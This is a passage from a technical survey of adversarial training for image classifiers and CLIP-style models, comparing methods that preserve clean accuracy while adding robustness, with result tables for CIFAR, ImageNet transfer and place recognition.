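| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.02% / 53.98% | 62.20% / 28.66% |
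| TRADES | 85.86% / 54.31% | 62.23% / 29.07% |
| HAT | 86.98% / 54.63% | 60.42% / 29.42% |
| ARoW | 87.65% / 55.15% | 62.38% / 30.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the helpers raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 1.1 points, back to the level of plain adversarial training, but on CIFAR-100 they lowered it by 1.8 points. Robust accuracy rose by about 0.3 points on both datasets. These results are weaker than the notable improvement in accuracy that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report.

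Yang, Kong and Kim's ARoW (Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization) does better by penalizing vulnerable images more heavily. It multiplies the TRADES penalty for each image by 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class under attack. An image with p = 0.9 gets a factor of 0.2 and an image with p = 0.1 gets 1.8, so the penalty is small for images that are already safe. But ARoW also softens the labels in the clean part of its loss, and the table doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

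Giving extra weight to vulnerable images can also make a network look more robust than it is. Yang, Kong and Kim tested GAIR-AT, an older method that gives larger loss weights to images near the decision boundary. Its CIFAR-10 network had 67.27% accuracy under 20-step PGD, far above every other method they tried, but only 46.41% under AutoAttack, the lowest of all.

### A separate ε for each image

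Every image normally gets the same ε in training, although some images are much easier to protect than others. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, set ε according to the margin that each image has in a network already trained adversarially at 8/255. They estimate the margins with DeepFool and sort the correctly classified images into three groups:

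| Images | ε in training |
|---|---|
| Misclassified | 0 |
| Smallest 40% of margins | The largest margin in this group |
| Next 30% | The average margin in this group |
| Largest 30% | The smallest margin in this group |

Suppose the margins at the two dividing lines are 6/255 and 12/255. The network then trains on images in the lowest group with ε = 6/255, on those in the highest group with ε = 12/255, and on those in the middle with values in between. An image with a margin of 1/255 is still attacked at 6/255, six times its margin. The method therefore makes difficulty vary less between images, but it doesn't match ε closely to each one.

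Liang and colleagues also change the loss in two ways. On attacked images, they add a penalty on the probability of the strongest wrong class to the cross-entropy. On clean images, they penalise the squared difference between the network's logits and those of a teacher. The teacher is a weakly robust network, trained at 6/255, because its boundary stays closer to a clean model's than a fully robust network's does. They report higher clean accuracy than other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with competitive robust accuracy. The preparation takes a lot of compute because it requires two complete adversarial training runs, one for the margins and one for the teacher. Neither run uses a clean model, so already having one doesn't obviously reduce the compute needed.

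In CIFAR-10, training images of different classes are more than 6ε apart in pixel space at ε = 8/255, so their perturbation sets do not overlap. This rules out a common argument for reducing ε on some images, that a large perturbation set may reach into another class. If a smaller ε helps here, the reason must be what the network can learn from a limited number of examples.

Reducing ε for too many images greatly lowers robustness, so a method needs to identify the images that can safely have a smaller ε. MMA, an earlier method, adapts the perturbation size to each image to enlarge that image's margin. In a collection of published results for PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues list MMA at 85.50% clean and 37.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is 2 points more clean accuracy and almost 13 points less robust accuracy than adversarial training with averaged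 weights.

### Robust Alignment

Wang and colleagues weakened the training attack on boundary images, which the network classifies correctly but an attack of 0.8/255 (one tenth of the usual ε) can flip. This raised clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy. One likely reason is that such an image's margin would have to grow more than tenfold for it to count as robust. Training on a full-strength attack distorts the decision boundary and still rarely makes the image robust.

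This may be compatible with ARoW, even though ARoW penalizes vulnerable images most heavily. ARoW raises the penalty for every image that does badly at the full ε, roughly half of CIFAR-10, while the boundary images are only those that fail at a tenth of ε. A larger penalty could help with an image whose margin is 6/255 but be wasted on one whose margin is 0.5/255.

Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think that full-strength perturbations of boundary images act as noise, which creates a mismatch between the input and the network's internal representation of it. In an ideal network, the representation would move in proportion to the perturbation:

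h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x + Δ) − h(x) ), for every μ from 0 to 1

Here h is the output of any layer and Δ is the adversarial perturbation. Half the perturbation should move the representation half as far, while the predicted label stays the same. The experiments measure accuracy, not how closely the networks satisfy this equation, so they are better evidence for the method than for the explanation.

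The training method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), has two parts. The first is a weaker attack on some images. At each step, RAAT attacks every image at 0.8/255. If the network still classifies an image correctly, it trains on a version attacked at 8/255. Otherwise, it trains on the 0.8/255 version. Images that the network misclassifies without an attack normally get the weaker attack too.

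The second part is a consistency penalty. RAAT makes two randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image, a and b, and attacks both to get a′ and b′. It then blends the attacked versions in a random proportion c and penalises the difference

JS( f(c·a′ + (1 − c)·b′), c·f(a) + (1 − c)·f(b) )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The penalty encourages the prediction for the blend of attacked images to match the same blend of the predictions for the unattacked ones. Wang and colleagues show that, for very small perturbations, a penalty of this kind reduces to second and higher derivatives of the network's output, so it favours a locally linear output, much as curvature regularisation does.

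They also give a statistical argument for consistency penalties, using the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues. In that model, a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap between clean and robust generalisation, where d is the input dimension. But the proof assumes fresh unlabelled examples, and RAAT uses altered copies of existing images, which can't supply as much new information.

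The networks trained for 110 epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.1, with no clean pre-training. The table gives clean and robust accuracy, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method whose simpler consistency penalty compares the predictions for a′ and b′ directly.

| Data and network | Plain adversarial training | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
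| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% |

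RAAT raised robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points over plain adversarial training in all six cases. Clean accuracy rose by as much as 2 points, but in two cases it barely changed. RAAT's advantage over Cons-AT is smaller, and on the two harder datasets the WideResNet had almost a point less clean accuracy with RAAT than with Cons-AT. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT is ahead of Cons-AT by less than 0.3 points on both measures, which is about how much single runs vary. When Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of RAAT separately on CIFAR-10, each improved both clean and robust accuracy.

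With ℓ2 perturbations of radius 128/255, the gains over plain adversarial training were slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 87.76% to 89.17% and its robust accuracy from 66.36% to 67.95%. Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger existing method that averages weights during training. On a PreActResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. So RAAT still helps on top of other improvements, but a gain of about a point is small compared with the 11 or 12 points of clean accuracy that a ResNet-18 loses through adversarial training on CIFAR-10. RAAT also needs two full attacks and a weak one for each image, which at least doubles the computation for attacks.

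In fine-tuning from a clean model, the rule for boundary images would apply to many more images at first, because a clean network has small margins almost everywhere. These images would fail the weak attack and train at 0.8/255, and each would move to the full ε of 8/255 once the network classified it correctly under that attack. This resembles the gradual schedule that helps clean backbones learn new tasks, except that ε would rise in a single step for each image. The rule would be worth testing here because it doesn't require choosing epochs in advance.

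### Separate classes for perturbed images

Another approach gives attacked images their own classes. The output layer doubles in size, so a CIFAR-10 classifier has both a "frog" and a "perturbed frog" class, and likewise for the other nine categories. During training, clean images keep their original labels and attacked images get the matching "perturbed" labels. After training, the two classes in each pair count as the same answer.

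The boundary between "frog" and "perturbed frog" can then be arbitrarily close to an image, because crossing it doesn't change the final answer. The network can learn several simpler boundaries instead of one complicated boundary around both kinds of frog. The larger output layer adds almost no computation. But an attack used for testing has to search for a perturbation that leads to a class outside the pair. If it only lowers the "frog" score, it may stop at "perturbed frog", and the classifier will appear more robust than it is.

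A clean classifier fits this design well because its trained output layer already covers half of the classes. The other half could start as a copy of the same weights, which would avoid the randomly initialized output layer that causes trouble in fine-tuning for new tasks.

### Updating only some of the weights

If adversarial training changed only the weights that robustness needs, the remaining weights might preserve the clean classifier's accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, tested this idea on networks with clean ImageNet pre-training, so their results bear directly on a clean start. Their method, Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), first runs one epoch of adversarial training to score each weight θᵢ:

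sᵢ = average of |∂L(θ, x + δ, y) / ∂θᵢ|

The score is high if the adversarial loss is sensitive to that weight. SAFT selects the 5% of weights with the highest scores and then trains only those:

θ ← θ − η · (m ⊙ ∇L)

Here η is the learning rate, m is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for a frozen one, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. In transformers, the search covers only the large matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers.

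The choice of which weights to update strongly affects both clean and robust accuracy. In a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10, the 5% of weights with the largest gradients accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Updating them gave 82.55% clean accuracy and 44.41% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Updating a random 5% gave 52.32% and 11.92%, while choosing the weights by their gradients on clean images gave 54.33% and 25.36%.

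But freezing the rest did not preserve clean accuracy. The table compares SAFT with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. All runs lasted 40 epochs.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy before | All weights | LoRA | SAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% / 41.16% | 79.51% / 38.63% | 82.55% / 41.61% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.49% | 83.09% / 40.53% | 75.57% / 34.97% | 78.13% / 38.47% |
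| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.26% | 72.00% / 35.92% | 67.29% / 29.85% | 67.37% / 33.20% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% / 22.58% | 60.78% / 19.76% | 62.60% / 21.80% |
| ViT-B, Tiny-ImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% / 14.92% | 55.53% / 4.89% | 54.40% / 14.34% |

SAFT is clearly more robust than LoRA, especially on Tiny-ImageNet. But its clean accuracy is 1.5 to 5 points lower in every row than when all the weights are updated, and its robust accuracy is higher only in the first row. Clean accuracy also rises when more weights are trainable. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, it is 81.51% with 1% of the weights trainable, 82.66% with 7% and 85.04% with all of them. Adapting to attacks evidently disturbs the clean classifier's behaviour even if few weights change, and the frozen weights can't adjust to compensate.

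Wang, Ding and Wang set to zero the 5% of weights with the largest adversarial gradients in the fully fine-tuned ViT-B. Accuracy under PGD fell from 43.60% to 3.70%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 29.82%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered each by only 3 or 4 points. The selected weights are therefore important for both kinds of accuracy, so changing them to protect one risks harming the other.

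SAFT with the TRADES loss is the exception. On the same network and data, it reached 87.00% clean and 41.04% robust accuracy, against 86.24% and 41.38% for full fine-tuning with TRADES. The clean term in TRADES may help the few trainable weights correct errors on clean images. Even LoRA matched the clean accuracy of full fine-tuning when both used TRADES (86.26%), although its robust accuracy was lower (38.00%). The three methods were within a point of each other in clean accuracy with TRADES, compared with up to 5.5 points apart with the plain loss.

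Accuracy in this study is also low for the architectures. Hua and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a clean Swin-Base at the same radius and got 87.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 51.8% under PGD. Wang, Ding and Wang got 72.00% and 39.03% with the same architecture. They changed the patch size to suit 32-pixel images, which probably made the pre-trained weights less useful. SAFT could rank differently against full fine-tuning in a stronger setup.

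SAFT's practical advantage is that it uses less memory. On ViT-B it lowered peak memory from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB, about 15%, but the time per step stayed the same because it still computes every gradient. Its choice of weights becomes outdated during training, and by epoch 10 only 56% of the highest-scoring weights were among those selected at the start. Selecting weights again during training might help, but Wang, Ding and Wang did not test this.

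Robust critical fine-tuning (RiFT) works from the opposite side. It starts from a network that is already robust and trains part of it on clean images to regain accuracy. Doing this to the whole network can be disastrous, as it was for Hua and colleagues' robust Swin, so RiFT looks for a module, such as a single layer, that robustness hardly depends on. It scores each module i by the largest rise in adversarial loss that a limited change to its weights can cause:

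criticality of i = max over ‖Δᵢ‖ ≤ r‖θᵢ‖ of [ L_adv(θ + Δᵢ) − L_adv(θ) ]

L_adv is the adversarial loss, Δᵢ is a change to the weights of module i alone, and r limits the relative size of that change. If even the worst change within this limit does little harm, clean training within the limit should also do little harm. RiFT fine-tunes the lowest-scoring module on clean images, then blends the old and new weights to keep as much robustness as possible. The owner of a clean classifier would have to fine-tune it adversarially before applying RiFT.

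### Mixing clean and robust weights

Blending also works without choosing a module. Adversarial fine-tuning from a clean start leaves two networks with the same architecture, the clean one and the robust one, and any weighted average of their weights is another network:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_clean + t · θ_robust

The mixed classifier is the clean one at t = 0 and the robust one at t = 1. In the linear example, mixing the weights (1, 9) and (1, 0) at t = 1/3 gives (1, 6), which has the clean accuracy of (1, 9) and the robust accuracy of (1, 0). Trying ten values of t requires ten tests and no further training.

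This guarantee does not hold for deep networks. Their outputs do not change in proportion to their weights, so a mixture can be worse than both of the networks it came from. Starting from the clean network makes a good mixture more likely, because the robust network's neurons began as the clean network's neurons. Two networks trained from different random weights may have similar neurons in different positions, so averaging their weights can combine unrelated neurons. Longer fine-tuning increases the risk of a bad mixture because it moves the weights further from their starting values. If the networks use batch normalisation, each mixture also needs new running averages, because neither network's stored values will fit it.

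A related technique averages the weights along a single adversarial training run:

θ_avg ← 0.999 · θ_avg + 0.001 · θ

After each update, the average moves a thousandth of the way towards the current weights. It therefore mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, which is two to three epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Storing the average takes some memory, but updating it takes almost no computation. In the published results for PreActResNet-18 collected by Wang and colleagues, plain adversarial training with this kind of averaging has 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding a loss that trains the network to imitate another network's outputs gives 84.06% and 49.82%. ReBAT, which also averages, has 82.09% and 50.72%. The three methods differ by less than 2 points in clean accuracy and less than 1 point in robust accuracy, and none is highest on both.

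### Choosing among the methods

For a classifier that already does its task, the most promising addition is a loss that keeps its outputs close to the clean model's. The clean model is already available, and LBGAT showed the largest gains in clean accuracy, at least on CIFAR-100. Averaging the weights and testing a few mixtures take little computation, so they are worth trying in any run. The margin-based methods need more computation and have smaller or less certain benefits. Sparse fine-tuning makes sense mainly when memory is short, preferably with the TRADES loss.

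| Method | Clean start tested? | What it keeps | Extra cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBGAT | No | Robust accuracy of TRADES, with 3 to 14 points more clean accuracy | A second, smaller network in training | A robust network can imitate the guide's logits |
| Helper examples (HAT) | No | Robust accuracy of TRADES; clean accuracy up on CIFAR-10, down on CIFAR-100 | A clean model and one more image per example | Margin beyond ε lowers clean accuracy |
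| ARoW | No | Both accuracies slightly above TRADES | Almost none | Vulnerable images deserve more of the penalty |
| Moderate margins | No | Competitive robust accuracy with higher clean accuracy | Two earlier robust training runs | Margins in one robust network suit the training of another |
| Robust Alignment (RAAT) | No | Robust accuracy, plus up to 2 points of clean accuracy | At least twice the attack computation | The network can't protect images very close to the boundary |
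| Separate classes | No | The ordinary classes for clean images | A larger output layer | Several simple boundaries are easier to learn than one complicated one |
| Sparse fine-tuning (SAFT) | Yes | Most of the robust accuracy, but less clean accuracy than full fine-tuning under the plain loss | One epoch to choose the weights; 15% less memory | The weights chosen at the start remain the right ones |
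| RiFT | No, robust start | Robustness, while one module relearns clean images | A score for every module and a short clean run | Some module matters little for robustness |
| Mixing clean and robust weights | Needs a clean and a robust model | An adjustable share of each network | One test per mixture | Networks between the two also work well |

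## Keeping accuracy on tasks outside the fine-tuning data

A classifier used for only one task can lose clean accuracy only on that task, but some pre-trained models can also classify images for tasks they were never trained on. Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet can make such a model more robust on many of these tasks, but it often lowers clean accuracy on them far more than on ImageNet.

### Matching images with text

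The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder φ and text encoder ψ each turn their input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, in a space shared by images and texts. Pre-training on about 400 million captioned images moved each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a text t for each class, such as "a photo of a frog". The score of class k is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

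f_k(x) = cos( φ(x), ψ(t_k) )

CLIP predicts the class with the highest score. This method is called zero-shot classification because a new task requires only a new list of texts, whose embeddings serve as the output layer. CLIP divides the scores by a small temperature τ before applying the softmax. With τ = 0.01, a cosine similarity that is 0.05 higher makes one class about 150 times as probable as another.

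An attacker can use PGD to raise this classifier's loss, as with any other classifier. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports that a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder had an average accuracy across 16 datasets of 65.6% on clean images and 0.35% under attack at ε = 2/255. Robustness work on CLIP mostly uses ε between 1/255 and 4/255.

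### Training on one set of labels

The most direct remedy is text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), which Mao and colleagues proposed. It is plain adversarial training of the image encoder on ImageNet, with the text encoder frozen and the 1,000 class texts as a fixed output layer. The loss on an attacked image x′ is

−log( e^(f_y(x′)/τ) / Σ e^(f_k(x′)/τ) ), summed over the ImageNet classes k

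*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied TeCoA to a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) at 2/255. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but the average over 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%, a loss that testing only on ImageNet would miss.

The loss depends only on how an image compares with the ImageNet texts, so training can distort how it compares with any other text. For example, ImageNet has a single class for airliners, so features that distinguish one airliner from another don't help to classify its images. If an attacker can exploit those features, removing them can lower the loss. The results fit this explanation. Accuracy fell from 31.8% to 14.0% on aircraft variants and from 77.9% to 50.1% on car models, but only from 99.3% to 96.1% on STL-10, which has ten classes of common animals and vehicles.

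Some of the accuracy loss on other datasets occurs even when fine-tuning uses only clean images. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 CLIP on 100,000 clean ImageNet images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, while the average over 14 other datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%. Fine-tuning on the same number of captioned web images instead left the average almost unchanged, at 62.1%. TeCoA lowered the average to 51.4%, so most of the loss seems to come from the adversarial part of the training, although TeCoA also used about 12 times as many images.

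### Staying close to the original features

Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE), the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses neither labels nor texts. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, φ_org, and minimises

max over x′ in the perturbation set of ‖φ(x′) − φ_org(x)‖²

The attack pushes the features of the altered image as far as it can from the original model's features of the clean image, and the update pulls them back. The perturbation set includes the unaltered image, so a low loss also means that the clean features have hardly moved. This protects the image's relation to every text. For any text t, the cosine between image and text changes by at most

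2 · ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖ / ‖φ_org(x)‖

If the original embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.1, its cosine similarity to any fixed vector changes by at most 0.02. Earlier methods that train a model to match a clean classifier's outputs preserve accuracy only on the classes in those outputs.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods for two epochs on ImageNet. Robust accuracy here is under the first two attacks of AutoAttack:

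| ViT-L/14 model | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

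FARE has about 7 points more clean accuracy on the other datasets at either training radius. Its half-point lead in robust accuracy at 4/255 is less meaningful because it comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which FARE scores 50.2%, about the same as guessing. Without PCAM, the two methods are within 0.1 points of each other.

The protection also depends on the training images. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to about 25% with FARE and 26% with TeCoA. FARE preserves the original model's features on images like those in ImageNet, but its loss doesn't directly constrain features on satellite photographs.

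Keeping the features in place also helps other systems that take CLIP's embeddings as input, such as LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder without retraining anything else. On a standard captioning test, LLaVA scored 115.5 with the original CLIP, 109.9 with FARE and 98.4 with TeCoA (both trained at 2/255). Under attack at 2/255, the scores were 4.0, 53.6 and 44.2, respectively. TeCoA does worse than FARE partly because its loss ignores the length of the embedding, which LLaVA uses.

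### A limit on how far clean features may move

FARE has no separate control over clean accuracy. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that at a large ε its clean accuracy collapses early in training and does not fully recover. Their method, Lagrangian-Optimized Robust Embeddings (LORE), minimises the same adversarial loss subject to a limit on the clean features:

‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ_org(x)‖²

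The number ρ sets how far the features of a clean image may move, relative to their original length. Neural network training can't enforce such a limit exactly, so LORE turns it into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

‖φ(x′) − φ_org(x)‖² + λ(x) · ( ‖φ(x) − φ_org(x)‖² − ρ‖φ_org(x)‖² )

A small second network computes the weight λ(x) from the original embedding. Training alternates between several steps of the image encoder, which lower the whole expression, and one step of the second network, which raises λ(x) for images beyond the limit and lowers it for images within the limit. Khodabandeh and colleagues got a worse balance between clean and robust accuracy with a fixed λ.

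These results give clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for a ViT-B/32 CLIP trained on ImageNet, averaged over 13 other datasets. The original model has 64.0% clean accuracy.

| ε in training and testing | FARE | LORE |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% / 35.6% | 60.5% / 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% / 26.7% | 57.0% / 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% / 18.2% | 50.2% / 22.5% |

LORE has higher clean accuracy and robustness than FARE, and its advantage in clean accuracy grows with ε. The gain in robustness is a little surprising, since a constraint limits which encoders training can choose and so can't reduce the lowest possible adversarial loss. Khodabandeh and colleagues think the constraint steers training away from poor solutions where FARE gets stuck. Raising ρ still increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy, as expected.

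The limit doesn't guarantee that the classifier's answers on clean inputs stay the same. It allows each cosine to change by up to 2√ρ, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.1, one of the values used. To guarantee that one class keeps a lead of 0.05 over another, ρ would have to be below about 0.00016. The evidence for the accuracy gains is therefore experimental and comes from particular datasets.

### Training on captions

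Another way to preserve CLIP's abilities is to continue its pre-training with altered images. This is the idea behind AdvFLYP ("Adversarially Finetune Like You Pretrain"), by Xing, Wang and colleagues. They collected a million captioned images from the web, about as many as ImageNet has, and trained the image encoder in batches of N = 256 pairs. If s_ij is the cosine between altered image i and caption j, the loss is

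−(1/2N) · Σᵢ [ log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s_ij/τ) ) + log( e^(s_ii/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s_ji/τ) ) ]

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. Because every image is also a wrong answer for the other captions, the attack has to optimise all 256 perturbations together.

The full version adds two penalties. One acts on the features of the altered image, the other on its matching probabilities over the captions in the batch. Both compare the current model's result with the original CLIP's result on the same altered image, and with the current model's own result on the clean image. The table gives averages over 14 datasets for a ViT-B/32, with AutoAttack at 1/255:

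| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP, probability penalty | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| AdvFLYP, feature penalty | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

The feature penalty mostly helps clean accuracy, and the probability penalty mostly helps robustness. Training the text encoder as well lowered accuracy by 2 points on clean images and by almost 4 under attack.

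Detailed captions seem to matter more than web images. Xing, Wang and colleagues had another model describe every ImageNet image. Training on those descriptions with both penalties gave a robust accuracy of 36.9%, less than a point below the web version. But training with the contrastive loss on ordinary class texts, such as "a photo of a dog", gave slightly lower robustness than TeCoA. When a batch contains several dogs, the loss treats the other dogs' identical texts as wrong answers. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports a gain from captions. Its model, trained on captioned photographs, was about 12 points more robust at 2/255 than methods trained with class labels, and its clean accuracy was slightly below FARE's.

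### The methods under one protocol

FARE's robust accuracy of 21.0% in that table is suspiciously low, since in most other comparisons it is about as robust as TeCoA or more so. Xing, Wang and colleagues trained with only two attack steps, compared with ten in the original work, which may have hurt FARE in particular. FARE's lead over TeCoA in clean accuracy is more consistent. For example, *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports average clean accuracy over 15 datasets of 62.5% for the original model, 58.3% for FARE and 53.6% for TeCoA.

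The October 2026 study by Cui, Guan and Zhang is the most recent to test TeCoA, FARE and AdvFLYP together. They trained a ViT-B/16 CLIP on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and in separate runs on ImageNet. The table gives average clean and robust accuracy over 16 datasets at ε = 2/255:

| Method | Trained on CC3M | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 50.9% / 25.9% | 53.4% / 30.2% |
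| AdvFLYP | 57.0% / 29.0% | not tested |
| PMG-AFT | 55.5% / 32.5% | 55.6% / 31.2% |
| FARE | 59.4% / 30.1% | 60.3% / 32.7% |
| TRAG | 61.8% / 35.1% | 63.0% / 39.1% |

PMG-AFT is TeCoA with a penalty on changes in the class probabilities. TRAG, by Cui, Guan and Zhang, adds a penalty on feature changes that is heavier in directions where small changes to a text move its embedding most.

FARE beats AdvFLYP on both measures here, and PMG-AFT is more robust than AdvFLYP. Xing, Wang and colleagues found the reverse. TeCoA, FARE and TRAG all did better when trained on ImageNet than on captioned web images, so the web images gave no general advantage. That comparison favours ImageNet somewhat, because three of the 16 test sets use its classes.

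This comparison omits LORE because LORE's gain of 2.9 points over FARE on both measures at 2/255 was obtained with a smaller network and a different set of test datasets. Adding that gain to FARE's row would give only a guess at LORE's results.

### A fixed accuracy budget in place recognition

For all these methods, the reported clean accuracy is whatever is left after training. But someone with a working system may have a fixed limit on how much accuracy they can lose. In November 2026, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara tested such a limit in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*.

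Place recognition is a retrieval task rather than a classification task. The model turns a photograph into a list of numbers called a descriptor, then finds the closest descriptor in a database of photographs with known locations. Recall is the percentage of query photographs whose closest match shows the right place, usually defined as within 25 metres. Both models in the study, SuperVLAD and BoQ, build on DINOv2, an image encoder pre-trained without labels. An attack of 1/255 on the query lowered the recall of both models to 0.2% or less on every test set.

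Kira and colleagues fine-tuned each model f, starting from the released version f₀, with a loss of three terms:

loss = ordinary retrieval loss on clean images + ranking loss on x′ + ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²

The ranking loss is low when the altered query x′ is closer to the hardest-to-match photograph of the same place than to the five most similar photographs of other places. The last term, the anchor, is FARE's loss applied to descriptors. A ranking loss alone is low for any arrangement of the descriptors that puts the right photograph first, even one that ruins matches on clean images. The anchor pulls the altered query's descriptor to the one the released model gave the clean query. The baseline, plain adversarial training, used a simpler ranking loss and no anchor. Both methods began with a clean epoch and then raised ε to 4/255 over five epochs, much like the schedules that help clean backbones,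 including CLIP's, learn new tasks.

Before the experiments, Kira and colleagues decided to accept a loss of at most 5 points of clean recall. Every three epochs they measured clean recall on 2,000 validation queries, along with robust recall averaged over attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. They then kept the most robust checkpoint within that limit.

Plain adversarial training had no checkpoint within the budget for clean losses on either model. By the first measurement, it had lost 9.5 points on SuperVLAD and 6.9 on BoQ. The anchored method reached a robust recall of 47.3 on SuperVLAD and 55.3 on BoQ, with clean losses of 4.6 and 4.7 points. Plain training exceeded that robust recall only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points. The anchored results are close to the budget, however, and in a second run on SuperVLAD the most robust checkpoint was 0.4 points over it.

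The budget held on the validation images but not elsewhere. These are averages over four test sets, with each method at its most robust checkpoint:

| Model and training | Clean recall | Recall at 2/255 | Recall at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperVLAD, released | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SuperVLAD, plain | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| SuperVLAD, anchored | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |
| BoQ, released | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
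| BoQ, plain | 63.4 | 47.2 | 31.6 |
| BoQ, anchored | 74.3 | 49.8 | 26.0 |

The anchored models lost 12 to 14 points of clean recall on average. The loss was about 2 points on one set of city photographs and between 17 and 24 on the two sets with large changes of season or light. SuperVLAD lost 6.5 points on one of these two sets when fine-tuned without attacks, so the attacks account for only part of the loss. Enforcing a clean-accuracy limit therefore requires validation images from every setting where the model will be used.

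### What the anchor gives up

At an attack radius of 2/255, the anchored and plain place-recognition models were about equally robust, but at 4/255 the anchored models scored 6 to 9 points lower. At 8/255, twice the training radius, their recall was at most 6.4 on any test set, while the plain models had recall of up to 31.0. FARE showed a similar pattern on the large CLIP model. Trained at 2/255, it was half a point less robust than TeCoA at that radius and 6.5 points less robust at 4/255.

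Anchoring a network to the original model probably reduces robustness because the original has fragile features, which also make a fixed clean guide hard to imitate. An anchor trains the network to reproduce these features, while a loss on labels or rankings lets the network drop them. The loss of robustness is greatest on the task whose labels the anchor ignores. On ImageNet, FARE, which uses an anchor, had 46.1% robust accuracy at 2/255, compared with 62.3% for TeCoA, which trains on labels.

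On other tasks, the anchor can still give higher accuracy under attack, because a model can't be robust on images it no longer classifies correctly. In tests by Cui, Guan and Zhang on a ViT-B/32, FARE identified car models with 48.7% accuracy on clean images and 9.0% under attack at 2/255, compared with 25.3% and 6.1% for TeCoA. TeCoA kept a larger share of its correct answers under attack, but FARE still had more because it started with nearly twice as many.

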